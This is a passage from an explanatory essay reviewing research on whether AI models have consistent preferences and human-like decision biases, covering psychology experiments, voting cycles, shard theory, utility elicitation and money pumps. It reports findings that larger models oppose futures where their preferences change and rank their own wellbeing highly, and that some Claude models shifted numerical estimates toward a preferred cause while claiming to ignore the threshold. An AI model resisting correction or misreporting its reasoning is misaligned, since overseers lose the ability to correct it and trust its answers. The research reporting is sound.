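Many of these experiments use famous questions that appear in the training data together with their answers, so a model may be reciting those answers. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic psychology experiments to GPT-3 and found framing effects and anchoring. They also found that small changes to the stories could cause GPT-3 to make large errors, which suggests that it partly relied on familiar wording.

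Recitation could produce the split that Bini and colleagues found. Textbooks give the right answer when they discuss the conjunction fallacy, but when they discuss attitudes to gains and losses, they report what most people chose, and often there is no right answer. A larger model that has memorized more of both kinds of discussion would look more rational about probabilities and more human about preferences.

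Bini and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They showed six of the models graphs of newly generated random numbers and asked them to predict the next ones, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The smaller models expected each number to resemble the last one too closely, as people do. The larger models were nearly right about the next number but made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. So the improvement in beliefs is at least partly real.

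The corresponding test of preferences is less convincing. Bini and colleagues showed the models 1,000 charts of share prices and asked how much they would invest. People invest more when the eye-catching days on a chart are good ones. The larger models came closer to this pattern than the smaller ones, but only Claude 3 Opus tended to invest more in those cases, as people do. In the GPT and Gemini families, the smaller models tended to invest less when the eye-catching days were good, and the larger ones had mostly just stopped doing so.

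A model's answers also depend on the role it takes on. When Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors, their answers to preference questions were rational about 4 percentage points more often. Telling them to act as ordinary investors had about the opposite effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, reasoning models told to act even mildly afraid never gambled. A model's role can also be unclear. In the same work, Qwen3-8B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, and it reasoned at length about whether an AI can have preferences and what the user was testing. Its reasoning ended with a decision to say that it was indifferent, but it answered $30.

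None of these experiments follows a model through a long task. Zheng's comes closest, with six decisions in a row, and even there the models' stated probabilities predicted their next choice poorly. An AI that buys supplies for a company for a month can run calculations, check its results and respond to real losses. Its answers to a questionnaire about coin tosses might not predict any of that behaviour. Long tasks also contain far more irrelevant context than questionnaires, so some failures could be worse there.

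### Which failures training copies

The table gives the most likely answer for each failure.

| Failure | Does training on human data copy it? |
|---|---|
| Errors about probability, such as the conjunction fallacy | Mostly not in larger models, which can also learn the right answers from text |
| Anchoring | In some models, though GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided it |
| Certainty effect (the Allais choices) | Not reliably: T5 showed it after fine-tuning, but OLMo leaned the other way |
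| Different attitudes to gains and losses | Possibly in older models, but the test can't rule out indifference |
| Loss aversion | In some models; it is weak in others unless the prompt describes it |
| Dislike of unknown odds | Probably, even with reasoning, but these tests don't show that models would pay to avoid them |
| Hyperbolic discounting | In some older models, on a well-known question |
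| Asking more for what one owns | No: Qwen3-4B did the reverse |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant context | Current models have it, but probably not for the same reasons as people |
| Favouring inaction in moral choices | Yes, and chatbot training appears to make it stronger than in people |

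## Several sources of action in one agent

When several parts of an agent share control of what it does, the agent can violate the axioms even if each part satisfies them. Committees are the clearest example, because anyone can ask the members what they want.

### A board that votes in circles

Bales imagines a company board with three members who decide by majority vote. Suppose they rank three plans as follows.

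| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board made up of Alice, Bob and Carol decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board therefore has circular preferences, although none of its members does.

A trader could use this cycle as a money pump, because a majority would pay for each switch from X to Z, from Z to Y and from Y back to X. A chair who sets the order of the votes can also pick the winner. To get X, the chair first holds a vote between Y and Z, which Y wins, and then a vote between Y and X, which X wins.

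Majority voting has this problem because it ignores how strongly members prefer one plan to another. If each member scored every plan out of 10 and the board added up the scores, its ranking would always be transitive. But this assumes that a point from Alice means as much as a point from Carol. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied voting rules that rank each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair, and that never overrule a unanimous preference. He proved that with three or more options, any such rule either sometimes fails to produce a transitive ranking or always follows the same member.

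Many successful companies have boards that vote by majority, and democracies can reverse their preferences whenever a different party wins. Bales offers this as only a suggestive argument that being vulnerable to money pumps does them little harm, or that something else makes up for it. Some reasons why the harm is small are obvious. If three board members rank three plans at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a circle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. None does if the members disagree only about how much to spend and each prefers plans closer to their own ideal amount. Boards can also refuse to reopen a question they have settled, which stops a trader from leading them around the circle for money.

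A divided board can still be predictable. If all three members want the company to survive, the board will vote for survival every time.

### Competing considerations in one person

One person's reasons can conflict in the same way. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners' rankings for intelligence, looks and wealth had the same pattern as Bob's, Carol's and Alice's rankings of the plans. Seventeen students chose in a circle, preferring one partner to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. All 17 circles ran in the direction that results from picking the partner who is better on more qualities in each pair, whereas random slips would have produced circles in both directions.

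A student who could convert looks and money into a common unit would not have had this problem. The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people have no universal scale of value and instead compare options by whatever value suits their current goals or state. On their account, Arrow's theorem therefore limits the consistency of a single person as well as a committee.

### Habits and plans

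People and other animals also seem to have more than one way of choosing what to do. The standard evidence is an experiment in which a reward loses its value. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that made them ill, until these rats stopped eating the pellets. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing led to.

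A rat that presses a lever to get food pellets should press less once illness has put it off them. In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets in training did press less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that had never been ill. The rats with more training were working for food they would refuse to eat, so no fixed utility for pellets fits both their pressing and their eating.

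The usual explanation, that the rats had formed a habit, relies on a distinction from computer science. A planning method called dynamic programming needs to know what each act leads to and how rewarding that is (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Reinforcement learning needs only samples of what happened, and its basic form updates only the estimate for the act just taken.

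Suppose a pellet was worth 1 and is now worth −1. A planner works out that pressing leads to a pellet and stops at once. A habit learner stores only a value for pressing, which is still 1. If each new pellet moves that value a tenth of the way towards what the pellet is now worth, the value falls below zero after seven pellets. In the experiment no pellets arrived, so a habit learner could not learn that their worth had changed. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain does both calculations and acts on whichever is more certain at the time.

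The evidence from people is weaker. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a button for a snack even after eating their fill of it, while those who had practised for one day pressed less. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training, including one that closely followed Tricomi's method.

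### The planner and the doer

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981 that a person is like an organisation with one planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, who each care only about the present.

Say someone has $9 to last three days, and their enjoyment each day is the square root of what they spend. The planner would like to spend $3 a day, for a total enjoyment of 3 × √3, or about 5.2. But the first day's doer spends everything, for a total of 3. The planner would therefore pay up to $6 for an account that releases the remaining money in equal daily amounts, because spending $1 a day also gives a total of 3. An expected utility maximiser with stable preferences would pay nothing for such an account, since it could spend $3 a day without one.

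Some people do choose to restrict themselves. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that paid no extra interest and locked up their money until a date or an amount they chose. Of these clients, 28% opened one. But some may have wanted to keep the money from their relatives, which a single consistent planner might also want to do.

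It is unclear whether the brain contains two such parts. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues found that some brain areas were more active when one of the rewards was immediate, and took this as a sign of a separate impatient system. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in much the same areas tracked how much a person valued a reward at every delay, which suggests a single system. A single system that discounts hyperbolically can also produce preference reversals, so changes of plan don't prove that a person has two systems.

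### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner extended the idea of a divided agent to all of a person's values. In their "shard theory" of 2022, a value is an influence on decisions, created by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. After this happens many times, the person has a "friendship shard" that favours plans involving friends when something brings friends to mind. Pope and Turner describe the active shards as bidding for and against plans.

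Several shards don't have to make an agent inconsistent. Suppose a work shard and a rest shard assign utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ to each way of spending the evening, and the agent chooses the evening with the highest value of

*w*₁ × *u*₁ + *w*₂ × *u*₂

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the two shards. If the weights are fixed, this sum is itself a utility function, and the agent is as consistent as its parts. If they depend on the context, the agent can lose money. At the desk, where the work shard has more weight, the agent pays to book a quiet room for the evening. On the sofa, it pays to cancel the booking. Both payments concern the same evening, and nothing about the evening has changed.

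The evidence for shard theory is mostly indirect. Neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain learns from rewards, and people clearly behave differently in different contexts. But many other theories, including older ones about habits, predict the same things. Testing for particular shards is difficult because they depend on a history of rewards that nobody recorded. The theory also has no agreed mathematical form.

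Researchers can run a more direct test on a small artificial network because they can look inside it. In 2023, Turner and several colleagues studied a network that others had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing them. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce several context-dependent goals in one system. It is weaker evidence about people, or about much larger models with more varied training.

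### Utility elicitation

To find out what a language model values, researchers often use utility elicitation, fitting a utility scale to the model's answers to many pairwise choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

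They fitted these frequencies with a random utility model in which every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and its own amount of noise σ(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about the most informative ones and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted answers they had held back.

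The fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by the MMLU knowledge test. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with the 25% expected if choices were made by coin toss. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

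Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Those for GPT-4o implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that the model's own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences had changed, though Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show current models actively resisting such changes.

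Averaging over both orders hides some inconsistency, as it did with Wasson and colleagues' moral rankings. A model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between every pair. Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have preferences that it may not have. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) criticise the heavy reliance on forced choices between two options because these don't isolate a model's genuine preferences.

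A more basic objection is that a model can rank outcomes consistently without wanting the ones it ranks higher. A model that knows the populations of 500 cities could consistently say which of any two is larger without wanting cities to grow. The five models tested in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ranked possible recipients of donations consistently by preference, but they also ranked them almost perfectly in alphabetical order when asked. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that large models have similar utilities because they learned from much the same text. A model may have learned only which outcomes people write about as good.

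Other tests have found less unity. Slama and colleagues cite Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), who used trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that most models had no unified structure of preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions with the models' choices in the last round of strategic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The fitted preferences mispredicted the results, most consistently the amount of money the models won for themselves.

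### Better prizes, same essays

If a fitted utility scale describes what a model is trying to achieve, the model should work harder for outcomes near the top of the scale. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

They first fitted each model's utilities in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

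The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better in each of 8,400 pairs, without seeing what was at stake.

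Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons for other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version of each pair, leaving out ties.

| First version | Second version | First judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to try harder | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
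| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect, whereas the instruction to try harder had a clear effect in 25 of them. A bigger difference in utility did not produce a bigger difference in quality. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not lead to better writing than a competition with no stated outcome.

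One might object that both outcomes were usually good, so a model that cared about them would do its best for either. Suppose a model chooses its level of effort *e* to maximise

*p*(*e*) × *U* − *c*(*e*)

where *p*(*e*) is the chance of winning, *U* is the utility of winning and *c*(*e*) is the cost of effort. If effort costs nothing, any positive *U* justifies doing as well as possible, and the models would treat both prizes alike. But then they would already be doing their best, and telling them to try harder could not have helped. If effort has a cost, the higher prize should have produced more of it. Either way, the results don't fit a model that sets its effort by these utilities.

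This argument assumes that the models knew how to win. The instruction to try harder made their texts longer and their vocabulary less common, and the judges tended to favour both. The instruction may have worked partly by suggesting a style that a model might not have thought of, even if it badly wanted to win. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor would pay. They wrote worse in the same kind of competition when the outcome was harmful, so they did not ignore the stakes entirely. But training to avoid helping with harm could produce that effect whether or not they believed the promise.

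The interval is also consistent with a small effect, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models. They mostly turned reasoning off, although allowing it on the essay task made no difference. Their result is strong evidence against using these fitted utilities to predict how well current models will work, but it doesn't show that the models have no goals.

### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

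Slama and colleagues found that whether a model's preferences predict its behaviour depends on the behaviour. They asked five models which of 72 recipients they preferred, and in separate conversations asked which one a user should donate to. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give donation advice when it involved recipients they preferred less.

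The preferences had little effect on how well the models did other tasks. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models answered slightly more accurately for the recipients they preferred. The larger of their two accuracy gaps between the most and least preferred recipients was less than one percentage point. A third model tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear pattern. On longer tasks that involved using tools or breaking into practice computer systems, no model's performance differed significantly, although there were too few trials to detect a small effect.

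However, values can influence answers that are supposed to be neutral. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the median of the model's usual estimates, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude Opus about 90%. The Claude models often revised an estimate until it crossed the threshold, while claiming to ignore the threshold.

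In another test, models had to pick one of two leisure activities at random for a group of friends. They tended to pick activities they had rated highly elsewhere, but this tendency disappeared when they could use a coin-flipping tool.

Betley and colleagues also found that models' effort correlated with their stated preferences, which is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's result. They told models to send Bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Models made more attempts for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory and used few recipients. Some were politically controversial, so trained caution about them may explain part of the effect.

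The results fit together if preferences mainly affect decisions that are directly about the outcome, such as which charity to recommend, which side of a threshold to land on, or whether to try a payment again, and have much less influence on how well a model writes or reads. The overtrained rats showed a similar split, since illness changed whether they ate the pellets but not how much they worked for them. A model can therefore be very consistent in pairwise choices without having one goal that governs everything it does. Betley and colleagues likewise do not assume that a model always pursues the values they found.

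### Agents trained on long tasks

Most of these experiments tested single answers, and Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum. Agents that work for hours may be more unified, because reinforcement learning on long tasks often rewards the final result, which favours tendencies that work together. If a coding agent has one tendency to finish quickly and another to test everything, and each keeps undoing the other's work, the task fails and training weakens both.

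The resulting unity may last only as long as the task. Developers train agents on many tasks with different aims, and the aim usually comes from the prompt. An agent trained this way can learn to pursue each goal very consistently without having a goal of its own that connects one task to the next. Hägele and colleagues found that models vary more as they take more actions, which also suggests that long tasks don't automatically make an agent coherent. No experiment described here compares an agent's stated preferences with its choices over weeks of work, so it remains unclear whether the unity outlasts a task.

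### Does the division carry over to AI?

This cause can also be present in AI systems, because a designer or a training process can produce several sources of action without a common scale. The maze network had at least two. AlphaGo combined a network's quick judgements with a slower search, much as Daw, Niv and Dayan think the brain does, but the search always made the final choice. Developers can avoid some conflicts by deciding in advance which part makes the final choice. This is harder in a language model, where training doesn't produce cleanly separate parts.

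A model pretrained on human text is also divided in a way that no single person is. It has learned to imitate many writers, so the aims it shows depend on the prompt. Pope and Turner treat people as evidence about how AI values might form, but people don't begin by learning to imitate many different writers.

Rewarding a system for the results of whole tasks pushes its parts to work together within each task. But ordinary chatbot training puts little pressure on a model to work harder for the outcomes it ranks highest, because raters judge an essay, for example, without knowing how the model ranks outcomes.

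## Pressures that remove failures

People become less inconsistent in some ways with practice, mostly where they make the same kind of choice often and soon find out what they lost by it. Other inconsistencies persist even when a month's income depends on the right answer.

### Practice and high stakes

In an experiment published in 2003, the economist John List gave each of 148 people at a sports-card show one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia, then offered to swap it for the other. He assigned the pieces at random, so about half of the people should have preferred the one they didn't get. Of the collectors who made fewer than six trades a month, 7% swapped, compared with 47% of more active collectors and 45% of professional dealers.

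In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011), market experience alone closed the gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell. List assigned the experience to people instead of comparing those who had sought it out, because active traders might simply be people who never minded parting with their things. The effect of experience can also carry over to other goods, but slowly. When List repeated the swap with mugs and chocolate bars in 2004, the reluctance to trade faded only in people with a great deal of practice, about eleven or more card trades a month.

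Economists have often assumed that large stakes would have a similar effect. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a right answer and others $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

In one problem, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5, but most people think of 10 first. Another problem was to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, if 1% of women have it and the test is positive for 80% of those who do and 9.6% of those who don't. The answer is 7.8%, and most people guess far higher. A third was to choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "every even-numbered card is green on the other side".

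| Problem | Right answers, $1.30 bonus | Right answers, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar trick question | 38% | 48% |
| Probability problem, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Probability problem, in counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Card problem, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Card problem, about under-age drinking | 59% | 62% |

Students with the larger bonus spent 39% longer on each problem, but only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The larger bonus did not weaken anchoring. An anchor 10 points higher raised estimates by 4.9 points with the small bonus and 5.1 with the large one. This fits poorly with the resource-rational account, which predicts that people will move further from the anchor when accuracy pays more, as they did in Lieder and Griffiths's experiments. A group of 68 economists and Harvard students had predicted that the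 large bonus would improve performance by about a quarter.

Enke and colleagues suggest that the students lacked a method, not effort. It is easy to check that the ball doesn't cost 10, because the bat alone would then cost 110. But thinking harder about the mammogram problem doesn't help someone who has never learned how to combine the two error rates. List's traders, by contrast, had many small losses and could see from each one what they had done wrong. However, the two sets of experiments covered different failures, so they don't prove that practice would have helped the students.

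### Markets with random traders

A market can also produce good results without improving anyone in it. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced people in an auction with programs that made random bids and offers. With the single restriction that no program could sell below its cost or buy above its valuation, the programs achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. A review by Ladley describes the comparison group as graduate business students trading in the same kind of market.

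A small example shows why the rule has such a large effect. Suppose one seller can supply a good for $2 and another for $8, while one buyer values it at $10 and another at $4. The largest possible total gain is $8, which occurs when the $2 seller sells to the $10 buyer and nobody else trades. If people trade at any price, both sellers eventually sell and both buyers buy, for a total gain of (10 + 4) − (2 + 8) = $4.

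Now forbid trades at a loss, and let the traders meet in random pairs. Each seller asks a random price between their cost and $12, and each buyer bids a random amount between zero and their valuation. When the $2 seller meets the $10 buyer, they trade 32% of the time. The $2 seller and the $4 buyer trade only 5% of the time, as do the $8 seller and the $10 buyer. The best pair therefore trades first with probability 0.32 / 0.42, or 76%. If another pair trades first, the remaining two can still trade, and the total gain is $4. The average gain is

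0.76 × 8 + 0.24 × 4 ≈ $7

or 88% of the maximum, although every trader is still choosing at random.

Some of the success also depends on the auction's details. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced Gode and Sunder's results and traced them to a previously unnoticed rule that every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers. High efficiency is also a poor measure of how individual traders fare, since a buyer who bids $9.90 for something available at $3 moves money to the seller without reducing the total gain.

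An AI system can therefore do well in a market, or inside a company with spending limits and approval rules, while its choices stay inconsistent. To predict what it would do without those rules, one has to know whether anything has changed the system itself.

### When a loss changes the agent

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, gives roughly four conditions for the threat of losses to make an agent more consistent without outside help:

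- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates the agent to become consistent. An agent could instead conclude that the series of trades was good, since it liked each one.
- The agent can alter its own preferences.

The Nairobi students were motivated and had a large reward at stake, but could not see their mistake. A person who makes the Allais choices can see the conflict once someone explains it, but rarely loses anything by it and may not want to change. An AI system could fail the first condition because its preferences are spread across billions of numbers, and the fourth because its developers control its training. The developers can meet all four conditions for it, but they would then be fitting the system to their own preferences.

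Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, nonetheless thinks there is a pressure towards consistency. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had objected that coherence arguments predict nothing, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace replies with the example of an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of deals first. But if the program wants both a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

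The pressure could act in three ways. An agent might reform itself, consistent agents might outcompete the others, or an agent's makers or a selection process might favour consistent agents. Grace focuses on self-reform and expects the other two to work similarly.

She next claims that reform usually makes an agent more goal-directed, meaning that it more consistently raises the chance of certain outcomes. Suppose an agent sometimes trades 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes trades a red ball for 10 blue ones. Each time it does both, it loses 5 blue balls. If it reforms, it will probably settle on a single rate of around 12 blue balls per red one, so that it wastes less and gets more of what it already wanted. It is much less likely to develop a taste for the exact series of trades it happened to make.

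Grace presents this as a plausible hypothesis and says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. The pressure has not been strong enough to stop people making the Allais choices. The argument is also more convincing for conflicts over prices than for conflicts between a goal and a limit. A coding agent that asks permission before deleting files on some days but not others could become consistent by never asking or by always asking, and always asking would make it less forceful.

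### Why an agent might leave a flaw alone

Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation completely, because the benefits of doing so are smaller than they look and the drawbacks larger. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses nothing to a money pump unless somebody knows those preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Most real exploitation doesn't depend on inconsistent preferences. Fraudsters supply false information, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and employers and states use economic power or threats. These methods would also work on a perfect expected utility maximiser.

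Repairing inconsistent preferences has several drawbacks. The effort could have gone into understanding the stock market, which might protect the agent better. Exact consistency also takes too much computation to achieve. An agent may even object to a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, and the original agent would consider that paying for a worse outcome.

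The size of the possible loss varies widely between models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models how likely a share's next-day return was to fall in various ranges. It put each question in a separate conversation, then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. Splitting one dollar equally between bets on the two narrow ranges and a bet against the wide one earns 1.1 cents whatever the share does. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

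Suppose a firm lets a model quote odds on $1 million of bets a year, and keeping the odds consistent would cost $5,000. If a share *s* of the bets comes from people exploiting inconsistencies, the firm's expected loss from them is

$1,000,000 × *s* × (guaranteed profit per dollar).

With Mistral's figure, this exceeds $5,000 when *s* is above 2.5%. With GPT-OSS-120B's figure, it is about $2,100 even if every bet is exploitative, so the firm should leave the flaw unfixed.

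Repetition can reverse that conclusion. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers an agent whose current forecast differs from the average forecast it expects to make after learning more. Let *D* be the largest difference between the two forecasts' probabilities for any event. The most a bettor can be sure of winning from the agent is then *D* / (1 + *D*) of its wealth, which is 4.8% if *D* is 0.05. If a bettor could win that share 100 times, the agent would have 1 / 1.05^100 of its wealth left, or less than 1%.

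Anyone can question a public AI model thousands of times, and every copy has the same flaws. Bales's point that hypothetical money pumps cost nothing is therefore weaker for a widely used model than for a person. But the firm can cap the bets or adjust the odds before publishing them, and both are cheaper than retraining. In the example from Andrews and Sarkar, raising the two small probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the large one by the same amount makes the published odds consistent and removes the sure loss, without changing the model.

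Yudkowsky's weaker claim, that a powerful AI will look consistent to people, avoids much of this objection. Such an AI might still make circular choices when working out how to avoid them is too hard, but according to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, people couldn't spot them either.

Checking can be much easier than choosing well, which weakens this argument. A short program can find contradictions in forecasts made by a system that forecasts far better than the program's author. Testers can also restart a model and ask related questions in conversations that share no memory, which nobody can do to a person. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models, still offered a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar on 48 of 100 occasions. Future systems may pass such tests, but greater ability alone doesn't guarantee it.

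### Training on checkable outcomes

Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, code and forecasts of events that have since happened. This training penalises any inconsistency that leads to wrong answers, but sometimes only slightly.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A model correctly gives it 70%, but when asked for the chance that it won't happen, gives 40%. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On the second question, the right answer of 30% has an expected score of 0.21 and the wrong answer of 40% has 0.22. Training on this score penalizes the error by only 0.01 on average, and the randomness of events adds a lot of noise. But a bettor who takes the other side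 of both bets at the model's odds makes a sure 5 cents for every dollar the two sides stake.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast events, without making consistency a target, and then tested its consistency on sets of logically related questions. Overall violations, measured by how much someone could be sure to gain by betting against the forecasts, fell by 15%. Violations of the rules for "A and B" fell by 75%, and violations of the rule that a consequence must be at least as likely as what implies it fell by 67%. The model also became more consistent across rewordings of the same question, but its answers to questions and their negations became less consistent.

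Training aimed at consistency removes more failures. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a method that cut the squared error on negations by 89%, from 0.047 to 0.005, and improved forecast accuracy. The training questions dated from March 2025 to February 2026 and the 1,587 test questions were later, so the improvement carried over to new events, but only within forecasting.

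Other results suggest that some training carries over further. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work in which models trained to imitate a program that updates its beliefs correctly also did better on new tasks. Andrews proposes penalising violations of the axioms during training. A developer could generate thousands of made-up budgets or bets, ask the model to choose, and penalise answers that no utility function or set of probabilities fits. This would not require anyone to supply right answers. It also would not make a model's goals good, since a model with terrible preferences can pass every such test.

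A penalty for inconsistency may have little to correct in budget choices. In a 2023 test that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on an efficiency index on which Dutch adults averaged 0.881, though the test used simple budgets with only two goods. In later work, telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices much less consistent. Andrews suggests testing consistency within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree. A penalty designed this way would not apply to differences between roles.

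A failure that doesn't lower the score can survive outcome-based training. For example, the dislike of unknown odds that remained in *Sparks of Rationality* did not lower the model's score. In the same experiments, the reasoning that made models more consistent also made them easier to sway with prompts that described an emotion. In Sun and colleagues' shopping questions, reasoning did not reduce the effect of irrelevant context. These experiments compare models with and without reasoning, not before and after reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence of what training does.

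Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that occurs, so it might also be unable to remove a failure that a model never avoids. *Beyond the Black Box (2026)*, a survey of theory about language models, reports that some researchers find reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at using reasoning it already had, while others find that long enough training produces new strategies. This dispute matters less for inconsistency than for hard mathematics, because a model that gives different answers to the same question already gives the better one some of the time.

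Training on human ratings pushes towards consistency in another way. Each answer's reward is a single number, so the ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the raters' majority votes do. But the model trained on that reward can still be inconsistent, and newer methods drop the single-number assumption so that they can represent groups who disagree. According to Rawat, no study has yet run revealed-preference tests on models trained by those methods.

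### Developers and customers

Developers also repair faults that they or their users notice. A chatbot that recommends an investment and then advises against it two messages later will draw complaints. But many inconsistencies go unnoticed because they appear only when someone compares separate conversations. If one user asks for the chance that a share will rise and another asks for the chance that it will fall, neither can see that the answers add up to 110%.

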